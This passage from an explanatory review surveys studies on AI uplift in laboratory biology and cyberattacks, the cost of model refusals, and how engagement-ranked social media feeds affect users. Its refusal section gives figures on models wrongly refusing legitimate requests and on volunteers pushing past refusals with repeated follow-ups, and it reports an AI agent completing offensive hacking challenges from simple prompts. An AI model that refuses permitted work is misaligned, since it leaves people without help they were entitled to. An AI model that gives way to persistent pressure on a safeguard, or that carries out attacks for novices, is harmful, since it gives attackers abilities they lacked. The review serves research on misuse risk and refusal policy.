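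With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The AI group's success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the comparison group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. There were signs that the assistants helped with earlier stages, as the AI group did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis they added after seeing the results put the effect on a typical task at about 1.4 times, though its range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no effect. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because much laboratory skill is manual and easier to watch than to read about.

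The results are very different for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The study was small. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 did the programming tasks.

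The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. On these tasks the models supplied most of the skill, and some users seem to have wasted part of it. This substitution of the model's skill for the user's makes inexperience a much weaker safeguard. In the laboratory, where the models could only advise, as in the Kenyan trial, inexperience still stopped most people in 2025.

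### Trials in cybersecurity

An attack on a computer system also happens on a screen, so an AI agent can in principle do all of it, though the chatbots of 2025 mostly couldn't. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, in which 157 people were given practice systems to break into and half of them had AI tools. The tools' effects on completing a whole attack were mostly too small or uncertain to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI.

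On the easiest attack, AI raised completion rates by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. These estimates are uncertain, but they fit the many productivity studies in which weaker workers gained most. The help mattered most to novices at the start, when the researchers think it gave them some basic skills and a reason to continue.

A few months later, that conclusion was out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent running Anthropic models that were publicly available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that drew on no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process stalled.

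The second study was not a trial, and no novices took part. The researchers infer that novices could do the same because their own prompts required no expertise. That seems reasonable for these challenges, but the target systems were passive. A real target may have defenders who notice the attack and can use AI too. Still, the two studies show how quickly uplift can go from negligible to large once an agent can finish the task itself. The laboratory trial tested 2025 models, so its result may also be out of date, although an agent has fewer opportunities to take over physical work.

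### What misuse reports can add

Trials study volunteers rather than criminals, so evidence about real misuse has to come from elsewhere. Developers are well placed to provide some of it because they can see how people use their services. Aguirre and colleagues note that industry reporting has already identified the first real cases of AI misuse in cyberattacks.

A well-documented case proves that somebody used a model for a harmful purpose and may show which parts of the work the model did. It doesn't show how much the model added to what the attacker could already do, because nobody knows what the same person would have achieved with a search engine or another company's model. A count of cases also doesn't show how common misuse is. If a developer bans 50 accounts, it may have caught nearly all the offenders or very few of them, and a rise to 100 the next year could reflect more misuse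 or better detection. Developers also can't observe people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. This would make it easier to check whether the misuse developers detect matches the attacks victims suffer. They also want regulators to require developers to report how much uplift their models may provide.

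### Refusals and their cost

A model that refuses some requests amplifies some aims and not others. The developer's decisions about refusals therefore partly determine what the model amplifies.

When models refuse more often, some of the requests they refuse are legitimate. Meguimtsop and Acuna tested eight models on requests for help with misconduct and on legitimate requests from the same research situations. With no added instructions, the models refused 58 percent of the misconduct requests and 2 percent of the legitimate ones. Telling them to assess each request before answering raised these figures to 87 and 6 percent, and reminding them of the principles of responsible research raised them to 86 and 4 percent. Both instructions were in system prompts, where most of the warnings in the die-roll experiment had failed. Newer models may therefore respond better to a deployer's instructions,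 but this is uncertain because the tasks differed.

The cost looks larger once we allow for how few users have bad aims. Assume that 100 out of 10,000 requests are improper and apply those rates:

| Added instruction | Improper requests the model helps with | Legitimate requests it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 198 |
| Assess the request first | 13 | 594 |
| Remember research principles | 14 | 396 |

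Assessing requests first stops 29 more improper requests and turns away 396 more legitimate ones, or about 14 for each improper request stopped. The reminder stops 28 more and turns away about 7 legitimate requests for each, which makes it the better choice here. The share of improper requests is invented, and the legitimate requests in the test came from the same scenarios as the improper ones, so wrongful refusals would probably be rarer in everyday use. Whether 7 or 14 is too many also depends on the harm. Turning away that many legitimate requests is much easier to justify for preventing an epidemic than for preventing a padded list of authors.

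Wrongful refusals most affect people whose lawful work resembles a crime. A security tester and a burglar may ask the same question about the same lock, and the model usually can't verify which one is asking. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups. All the participants were volunteers with permission to attack the practice systems. The same refusals would have delayed a real attacker, but not necessarily prevented an attack. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

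Judging individual requests better would reduce both kinds of error, but that may be hard to do from the wording alone. When Meguimtsop and Acuna asked models directly whether requests involved misconduct, the models wrongly flagged about a quarter of the legitimate ones, and giving them explicit research norms didn't help. Developers can instead offer less restricted versions of their models to organisations they have vetted, so that access also depends on who is asking.

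## How recommender systems rank by attention

Users give social media feeds hardly any explicit instructions, so most large platforms choose posts by predicting engagement (measurable reactions such as likes, replies and viewing time). These reactions show what caught someone's attention, which may not be what they wanted to see.

### From thousands of posts to one feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest platform to examine because it has published much of its ranking code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August 2026 version, describes most of the following steps.

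1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. For each post, a model makes about 60 predictions about this particular user, such as how likely they are to like the post, reply to it or report it.
3. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.
4. It adjusts the scores and puts the posts in order. Posts from strangers keep only 75 percent of their score, for example, and a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent. The system picks 50 posts, drops any that fail its visibility rules, and shows 35.
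5. The platform records what the user does.
6. The user's recent reactions influence which candidates the system gathers next time, and the company trains later models on the reactions of all its users.

The third step is the core of the process:

score = sum of (weight of a reaction × its predicted probability)

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, and the model makes these predictions about two posts (the figures are invented).

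| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 + 0.50 = 0.53 |

Post A might be a friend's holiday photo, and Post B an insulting claim about the user's home town. Post B ranks well above Post A, even if the user would rather see the photo, because the formula has no term for that preference. Post A would rank higher with any reply weight below 1.75. The company sets the weights, which it applies to predictions based on the user's behaviour.

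### The weights X has published

Twitter first published its ranking weights on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* that no major platform had done this before. The original weights are in NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, and a revised set is in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

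X released rewritten code for its algorithm in January 2026, according to PPC Land in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Antipov reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) that X added the working weights on 13 August.

| | 31 March 2023 | Revised 2023 | 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 27 | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply compared with a like | 54 times | 27 times | 10 times |

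Social Media Today reported that the August weights also include 20 for copying a post's link and 4 for following its author. Some reactions count against a post: −31 for blocking the author, −43 for tapping "not interested", −59 for muting and −234 for reporting.

X's ranking formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that a particular viewer will react that way, not by the number of reactions a post has already received. Reports have a weight of −234 and likes have a weight of 0.5. If a viewer has a 1 in 2,000 chance of reporting a post and a 1 in 5 chance of liking it, the two terms are about −0.12 and +0.10. Some people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare reactions need large weights to have much effect on the score, so a high weight on replies doesn't prove that X values replies above likes.

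A post's reach isn't proportional to its score. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned that the effect on reach could be smaller or larger, because it depended on how users and the algorithm responded to each other.

The weights also change often. According to one user's reading of the code (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*), by early December 2026 the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. Only the ratios matter, since doubling every weight would leave the posts in the same order. By that measure, the "not interested" penalty had shrunk from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times.

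### Amplification compared with what?

Researchers who study feeds use "algorithmic amplification" to mean the extra reach that ranking gives to some posts. It is a fact about posts, and it leaves open whether the ranking amplified anything the user wanted. The usual measure is:

amplification = (reach under the algorithm ÷ reach under a baseline feed) − 1

A result of 0 means that ranking made no difference, and 0.5 means that it increased reach by 50 percent.

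How much a feed amplifies anger depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the accounts someone follows publish 200 posts in a day, 40 of them angry, and the feed shows 50 of the 200, including 15 angry ones. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) uses a proportional baseline. The feed shows a quarter of all posts, so the baseline is a quarter of the angry ones, or 10, and the algorithm amplified anger by 50 percent. But if there was a political row that evening, the 50 most recent posts might include 20 angry ones. Compared with that chronological feed, the same algorithm reduced anger by 25 percent. If the user would have picked only 5 angry posts on reflection, the algorithm amplified anger by 200 percent compared with that choice.

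A chronological feed is a popular baseline because many platforms offer one, but it isn't neutral, since it favours people who post constantly. The algorithm also shapes it over time, because users follow accounts that the ranking has shown them and writers learn to produce what the ranking rewards. Posts from strangers would have no reach in a feed limited to followed accounts, so the formula would divide by zero for those posts. Testing for selection requires the last of the three baselines, the user's choices on reflection.

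### Stated and revealed preferences

People's stated preferences are what they say they want, and their revealed preferences are what their behaviour suggests they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on Twitter in February 2023. The study collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

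The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political choices less than the chronological feed's political tweets (by 0.18). Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. For political content at least, the ranking seems to have favoured what held people's attention over what they said they wanted.

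The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and rating twenty tweets one by one is not much like scrolling. But the participants were judging their own feeds, so the result is hard to dismiss as a researcher's opinion of what people ought to read.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked more broadly whether the algorithm promotes posts that express its users' values. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, who stated their values and installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. A language model labelled the posts for 19 values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. The researchers then looked at which posts from followed accounts the algorithm was more likely to promote.

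The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if one list reverses the other. Users' values correlated at 0.302 with the posts of the accounts they followed, so people had chosen accounts that roughly suited them. The correlation with what the algorithm amplified was −0.150.

| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
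|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same measure in a second study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The misalignment for Democrats was weak but appeared both times. The sign changed for Republicans, so the safest reading is that amplification had little relation to their values.

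These figures describe a bias in the ranking, not the feed as a whole. The algorithm started with posts that mostly suited the user and somewhat favoured those that didn't, so the resulting feed could still suit the user fairly well. The figures also exclude posts from strangers.

Users underestimated the tilt. Both groups thought the algorithm amplified content slightly in line with their values. If people misjudge what a ranking does, it's hard to argue that they accept it by continuing to use it.

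### Replies and the feedback loop

The last row of the table suggests that the misalignment may come from replies. People liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to content that didn't. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says that the study found people more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That claim is too broad, since it holds only for replies, at most.

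Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the engagement the researchers recorded, but a high weight can make them count for more than likes in ranking. Suppose that 7 of every 100 reactions are replies, the other 93 are likes, and the model's predictions match these rates. Replies would then contribute about twice as much to posts' scores as likes at the revised 2023 weights (94.5 against 46.5), and about three-quarters as much at the August 2026 weights (35 against 46.5).

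Epstein and colleagues suggest that angry replies create a feedback loop. When a user replies angrily to a post, the model learns to predict replies to similar posts. The ranking gives weight to predicted replies, so those posts move up the feed, and the user replies again. The researchers think this happens more to Democrats because much of the popular content on X expresses values closer to those of Republicans.

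The loop is plausible, but the study only observed people's behaviour, so it can't show that replies caused the misalignment. The evidence on replies is also limited. It comes from 961 reactions by 149 people in a single day, and only about 65 of those reactions (6.8 percent) were replies.

An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt that the feedback loop is fast. In the summer of 2022, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a study with 742 participants, which they describe in ProMarket. They used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from a random group of users on Facebook, X and YouTube. People can't react to posts they never see, so a fast loop should soon have led the platforms to offer this group fewer toxic posts. Over six weeks, the platforms continued to offer them as many as before. X has since rewritten its system so that recent behaviour directly affects which posts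 it gathers, so the loop may be faster today.

X has also changed how it treats replies. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, confirmed in response to the study that angry replies had led people to see more ragebait, or posts designed to provoke them. He added that "this is no longer true", according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The month before, X had given its reply predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

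This is probably the change that *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 13 July. In the published code, when two people follow each other, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for their original posts. The new weight of 20 is a fourfold increase, not a fifteenfold one. If a user has a 2 percent chance of replying to such a post, the reply term rises from 0.10 to 0.40, which may be enough to move a friend's question above a stranger's insult.

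A likely reply to a stranger still has ten times the weight of a like, so the incentive to provoke people is smaller but still exists. X may have reduced it further since. Mick reports that the December code checks for labels on posts that push people to reply, and that such posts may get no credit for replies, although one of the necessary switches isn't public. Epstein and colleagues collected their data in 2024, so their correlations describe X as it was then and can't be used to test any of these changes. X has a good deal of control over the loop, since it can weaken it by editing a few numbers.

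### Feeds ranked by what users say they want

A platform could instead rank posts by users' stated preferences. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated and keeping the ten the user most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's.

However, the feed became less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People who choose their own posts may therefore see more views they agree with and no less contempt for their opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed contained much less of it and didn't shut out the other side. The test used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them from the engagement algorithm.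 A larger pool might contain more civil posts from opponents that users would be glad to read.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) had people set general priorities instead of rating every post, which would be exhausting. A language model judges how strongly each post expresses each of the same 19 values. The post's score is still a weighted combination, but the user sets the weight of each value and the system doesn't have to predict reactions.

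In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants could distinguish a version of their own X feed re-ranked by their chosen values from the ordinary one. This became harder as they combined more values. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to the original. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.06, which means that any two posts appeared in the same order in both feeds about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

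These experiments show that a feed can follow stated values closely enough for people to notice, but not that people would be happier with it after a month or keep using it. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds like this could create "value echo chambers", though he suspected that many people want to see diverse content.

### Whether impulsive reactions are the user's aims

A platform could defend engagement ranking by arguing that people choose what they click on. Their clicks may also be more honest than their survey answers, since people can easily claim an interest in serious journalism. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* gives this defence some support. It compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind, and they enjoyed it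 more.

But the same people felt they had spent their time less well. They didn't feel better off, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Enjoyment is a real benefit, so these impulses deserve some weight, but a service that learns only from clicks won't detect the regret.

In a survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts again. People wanted more money after seeing some toxic posts, which suggests that they had clicked on things they would rather have avoided.

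For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable sources. The participants blamed the gap on algorithms that put engagement ahead of quality, though they may have found it easier to blame an algorithm than themselves. We can't infer from these interviews how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't have one.

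Deliberate reactions, like impulsive ones, can lead a ranking system to show people posts they don't want. Someone who carefully corrects a false claim about vaccines doesn't want to see more false claims, but the system treats the reply as evidence of what they want to see next.

Ranking by engagement selects among a user's own impulses and considered wishes, and the company shapes the outcome when it sets the weights. Users have some say, since they choose whom to follow, and a post ranks much lower if the system predicts they will tap "not interested" on it. But Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely receive such explicit signals, so rankings still depend mostly on engagement.

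Platforms also have a financial reason to rank by users' impulses rather than their considered wishes. In the field experiment, hiding toxic posts cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 9 percent, and they saw and clicked on fewer advertisements. If people eventually abandon services that leave them feeling worse off, a platform might earn more in the long run by following their considered wishes, but it would lose advertising revenue first.

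## Whether feeds change what users believe and do

A ranking system determines which posts people see, but people can see thousands of angry posts without changing their minds. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) points out that outside audits of feeds can't establish whether what people see changes their beliefs. The best-known experiments on feeds found no change in political attitudes, though some later ones found changes, most of them small. The evidence that feeds affect how people spend their time is stronger.

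### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

During the 2020 US election campaign, academics and Meta ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some users' ordinary feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less incivility. Yet the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarization.

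Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea that feeds polarize people by surrounding them with others who agree. They cut the share of posts from like-minded sources from 53.7 to 36.2 percent for a random half of 23,377 Facebook users. After up to three months, this had no measurable effect on eight outcomes, including belief in false claims and affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other). The results were precise enough to rule out average effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction.

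Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons. Political posts made up only 6.9 percent of what the median Facebook user saw, and people get information from many other places. Persuasion is also hard during a heated election. For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced like-minded content, and increasing it might have had a larger effect.

Critics objected that Meta had changed the ordinary feed during the experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election, some to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the ordinary feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent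 around that time, so the emergency changes may explain much of the difference between the feeds.

This objection is strongest against the finding about untrustworthy content. It also weakens the finding about attitudes, since a temporarily milder feed could have hidden a polarizing effect of the usual feed. Meta couldn't block publication, and Nyhan and colleagues report that the lead academics had the final say over the analysis. But Meta controlled the feed used for comparison.

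A second problem would remain even if Meta had changed nothing. Most participants had used algorithmic feeds for years, so switching the algorithm off tests whether any existing effects fade within three months, and those effects might last longer.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. Working without X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The rest had been using the chronological feed, which made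 it possible to measure what happens when the algorithm is turned on.

The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with similar users who stayed where they were.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
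| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the figures in the right-hand column is distinguishable from zero. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (the plausible range is 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching it off moved people 0.02 standard deviations, also in a conservative direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. About three times as many people took part in the switching-off half of the experiment, so a reversal of 0.12 would very probably have shown up.

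Neither switch changed people's party identification or affective polarization. Opinions seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

The algorithmic feed had 20 percent more conservative posts than the chronological feed and 3 percent more liberal ones. It also had 27 percent more posts from political activists and 58 percent fewer from news organisations. The conservative tilt may predate Elon Musk, who had bought the company the year before. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* cites an earlier experiment in which Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries.

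### Why switching off did nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in whom people follow. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists, and some users followed them. The activists' posts would still appear in those users' chronological feeds after the algorithm was turned off.

Following a few new accounts can change a chronological feed a lot. Suppose someone follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day, then adds five activists who each post 20 times a day. Those five now supply half of the 200 daily posts. In the real experiment, after the seven weeks, the chronological feed would have shown people who had switched to the algorithm 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than it would have shown people who had not.

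The researchers did not separately randomise whom people followed, so they couldn't show directly that the new accounts had changed anyone's opinions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) makes such an effect more plausible. In that experiment, researchers encouraged young Americans to follow particular video creators before the 2024 election. Those who could earn money from quizzes about progressive-minded creators became more politically engaged and moved to the left on policy. So the effect of following someone isn't limited to conservatives or to X.

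The asymmetry may have another explanation. The people who started on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and they may differ from other users in ways that affect how they respond to an algorithm. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics didn't change the results, but the researchers couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

This is the best evidence so far that a feed can redirect its users as well as amplify them. People ended up with opinions about Ukraine and Trump that they would otherwise have been less likely to hold. They contributed to the change by choosing to follow accounts, and most of those whose opinions changed probably had some sympathy with the message already. But they chose from accounts that X's ranking had shown them.

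### Experiments that target hostile posts

Switching between two feeds changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues varied one kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American users of X, who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model identified posts expressing several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence. Participants used X as usual for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

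People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with plausible ranges that nearly reach zero, but their similar sizes and opposite directions are reassuring. The extension produced these effects by moving down an average of 85 posts a day in the first group and adding only 11 in the second. This fits Nyhan and colleagues' suspicion that adding polarizing content may have a larger effect than removing it, although Piccardi and colleagues didn't design their experiment to test that.

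The hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but the researchers found no lasting effect on emotions in the survey afterwards. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience. A feed can therefore change how people feel about their opponents without them realising that anyone has adjusted it.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, they studied 9,386 people and, for all but a control group, used a browser extension to alter their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds with one of five new ranking systems. Some systems moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion, for example, and one added news from reliable sources. On average, the five systems reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which would take a person from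 the 50th percentile to the 51st. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own.

The result was barely statistically significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes, but the estimates for all five systems were in the same direction. The effects were clearest for the system that added news (0.044) and one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones (0.042). The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

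*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, reports that active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. The team says it doesn't know why. Although the feeds made users less hostile, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations.

### What users think of everyone else

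A feed might change what people think others believe without changing their own opinions. William Brady and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build feeds. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2,000 users used one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election: one that ranked posts by predicted engagement, one that showed them chronologically, or one that limited the influence of extreme and very frequent posters.

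The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a lower figure of 57.3 percent for political posts after the election. Users of the engagement feed came to think that people in their network were more hostile to the other party. They also thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was, which surprised the researchers. Brady suggested to Kellogg Insight that users had seen the arguments such posts start and concluded that most people disapproved.

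Despite this, the engagement feed didn't significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result from two much larger trials, which covered 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Hardly anyone in the Bluesky experiment engaged with toxic posts. Most users were an audience for a small, noisy minority, so a feed that amplifies that minority's impulses can mislead everyone else about what people are like.

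After the election, people on the feed that limited extreme users enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed did. This conflicts with the slightly worse experiences that Stray and colleagues found, perhaps because the Bluesky feed changed whose posts people saw without trying to show them posts that would be good for them.

### Why the results differ

Short-term tests don't support the common belief that video recommendations radicalise people. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In most of the experiments, some participants got four recommendations split evenly between two sides of an issue, such as gun control, while others got three from the side they had just watched and one from the other. The unbalanced recommendations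 changed what people watched but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. A sequence of increasingly extreme videos had no substantial effect on attitudes either.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Algorithm off | 3 months | No change in attitudes detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | A third less like-minded content | 3 months | No change in attitudes detected |
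| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations on current issues, none on affective polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | No change in attitudes detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues, Facebook, Reddit and X | Five new ranking systems | Up to 6 months | 0.03 standard deviations less affective polarization |
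| Northwestern University, Bluesky | Ranking by engagement | 8 weeks | Others seem more hostile |
| Liu and colleagues, imitation of YouTube | More one-sided recommendations | 15–30 minutes | No substantial change in attitudes |

The platform probably explains part of the difference. About half of the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, compared with about 7 percent on Facebook. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources ended up removing only about one uncivil post a day, while Piccardi and colleagues moved dozens of hostile ones. An experiment may therefore change much of a feed but little of the content that affects politics.

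The starting feed matters too. An effect appeared in the one experiment that switched an algorithm on, but not in the two that switched it off. We should expect this if people keep following the accounts an algorithm introduced, even after it is switched off.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that results also depend on which outcome a study measures, because opinions about current events are easier to shift than loyalty to a party or dislike of its rivals. That explanation is incomplete, since Piccardi and colleagues shifted participants' feelings about the other party in a week. Their extension targeted the posts most likely to affect those feelings, whereas X's algorithm promoted entertainment as well as activists.

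The length of these experiments explains little of the difference in their results. A seven-day experiment on X found an effect, but a three-month experiment on Facebook did not. We can't infer the effect of years of videos from half an hour of them, and none of these experiments followed people for longer than six months, so the cumulative effect of growing up with a feed remains unknown.

### What a small average means across millions of people

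An effect of 5.5 percentage points on views about the Trump investigations is small for one person, but among a million people it amounts to 55,000 who hold an opinion they otherwise wouldn't, with a plausible range of 8,000 to 102,000. This calculation applies only to people like those in the experiment, who had been using a chronological feed. Most X users were already on the algorithmic feed, so the estimate shouldn't be multiplied by X's total number of users.

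Longer exposure would also not necessarily produce a larger effect. If seven weeks moved people by 0.12 standard deviations, a year might move them by the same amount, because those open to persuasion would already have moved. Stray and colleagues calculate that their 1.5-degree effect undoes two and a half years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization, which is about 0.6 degrees a year. The arithmetic is right, but the effect is still 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, and nobody knows how long it would last if the old ranking returned.

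An average change of 1.5 degrees could mean that everyone moved by 1.5 degrees, or that one person in ten moved by 15 and the others didn't move. Liu and colleagues therefore say that they can't rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups. An average also can't show that the feed changed any particular user's mind.

Effects may also be larger when a platform changes everybody's feed at once, since people influence one another. In 2010, researchers showed 61 million Facebook users messages encouraging them to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that the messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, or roughly one in a thousand, and that another 280,000 voted because of their friends. An experiment that alters a few thousand scattered feeds would miss most of the effect through friends. Stray and colleagues expect their own systems to work better at full scale,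 both because users influence one another and because creators would adapt to the new ranking. They may be right, but creators could also learn to exploit it.

Such numbers could decide a very close election if they reflected a shift towards one party, but extra voters split evenly between two parties would cancel out. The experiment on X, however, measured opinions rather than votes and found no change in party loyalty.

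### Habit and self-control

Feeds have a clearer effect on how much time people spend on them. Guess and colleagues found that people spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram without the algorithm. On X, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. More time is a problem when people use a feed more than they want to, but it isn't necessarily one otherwise, since people also spend longer with a good book.

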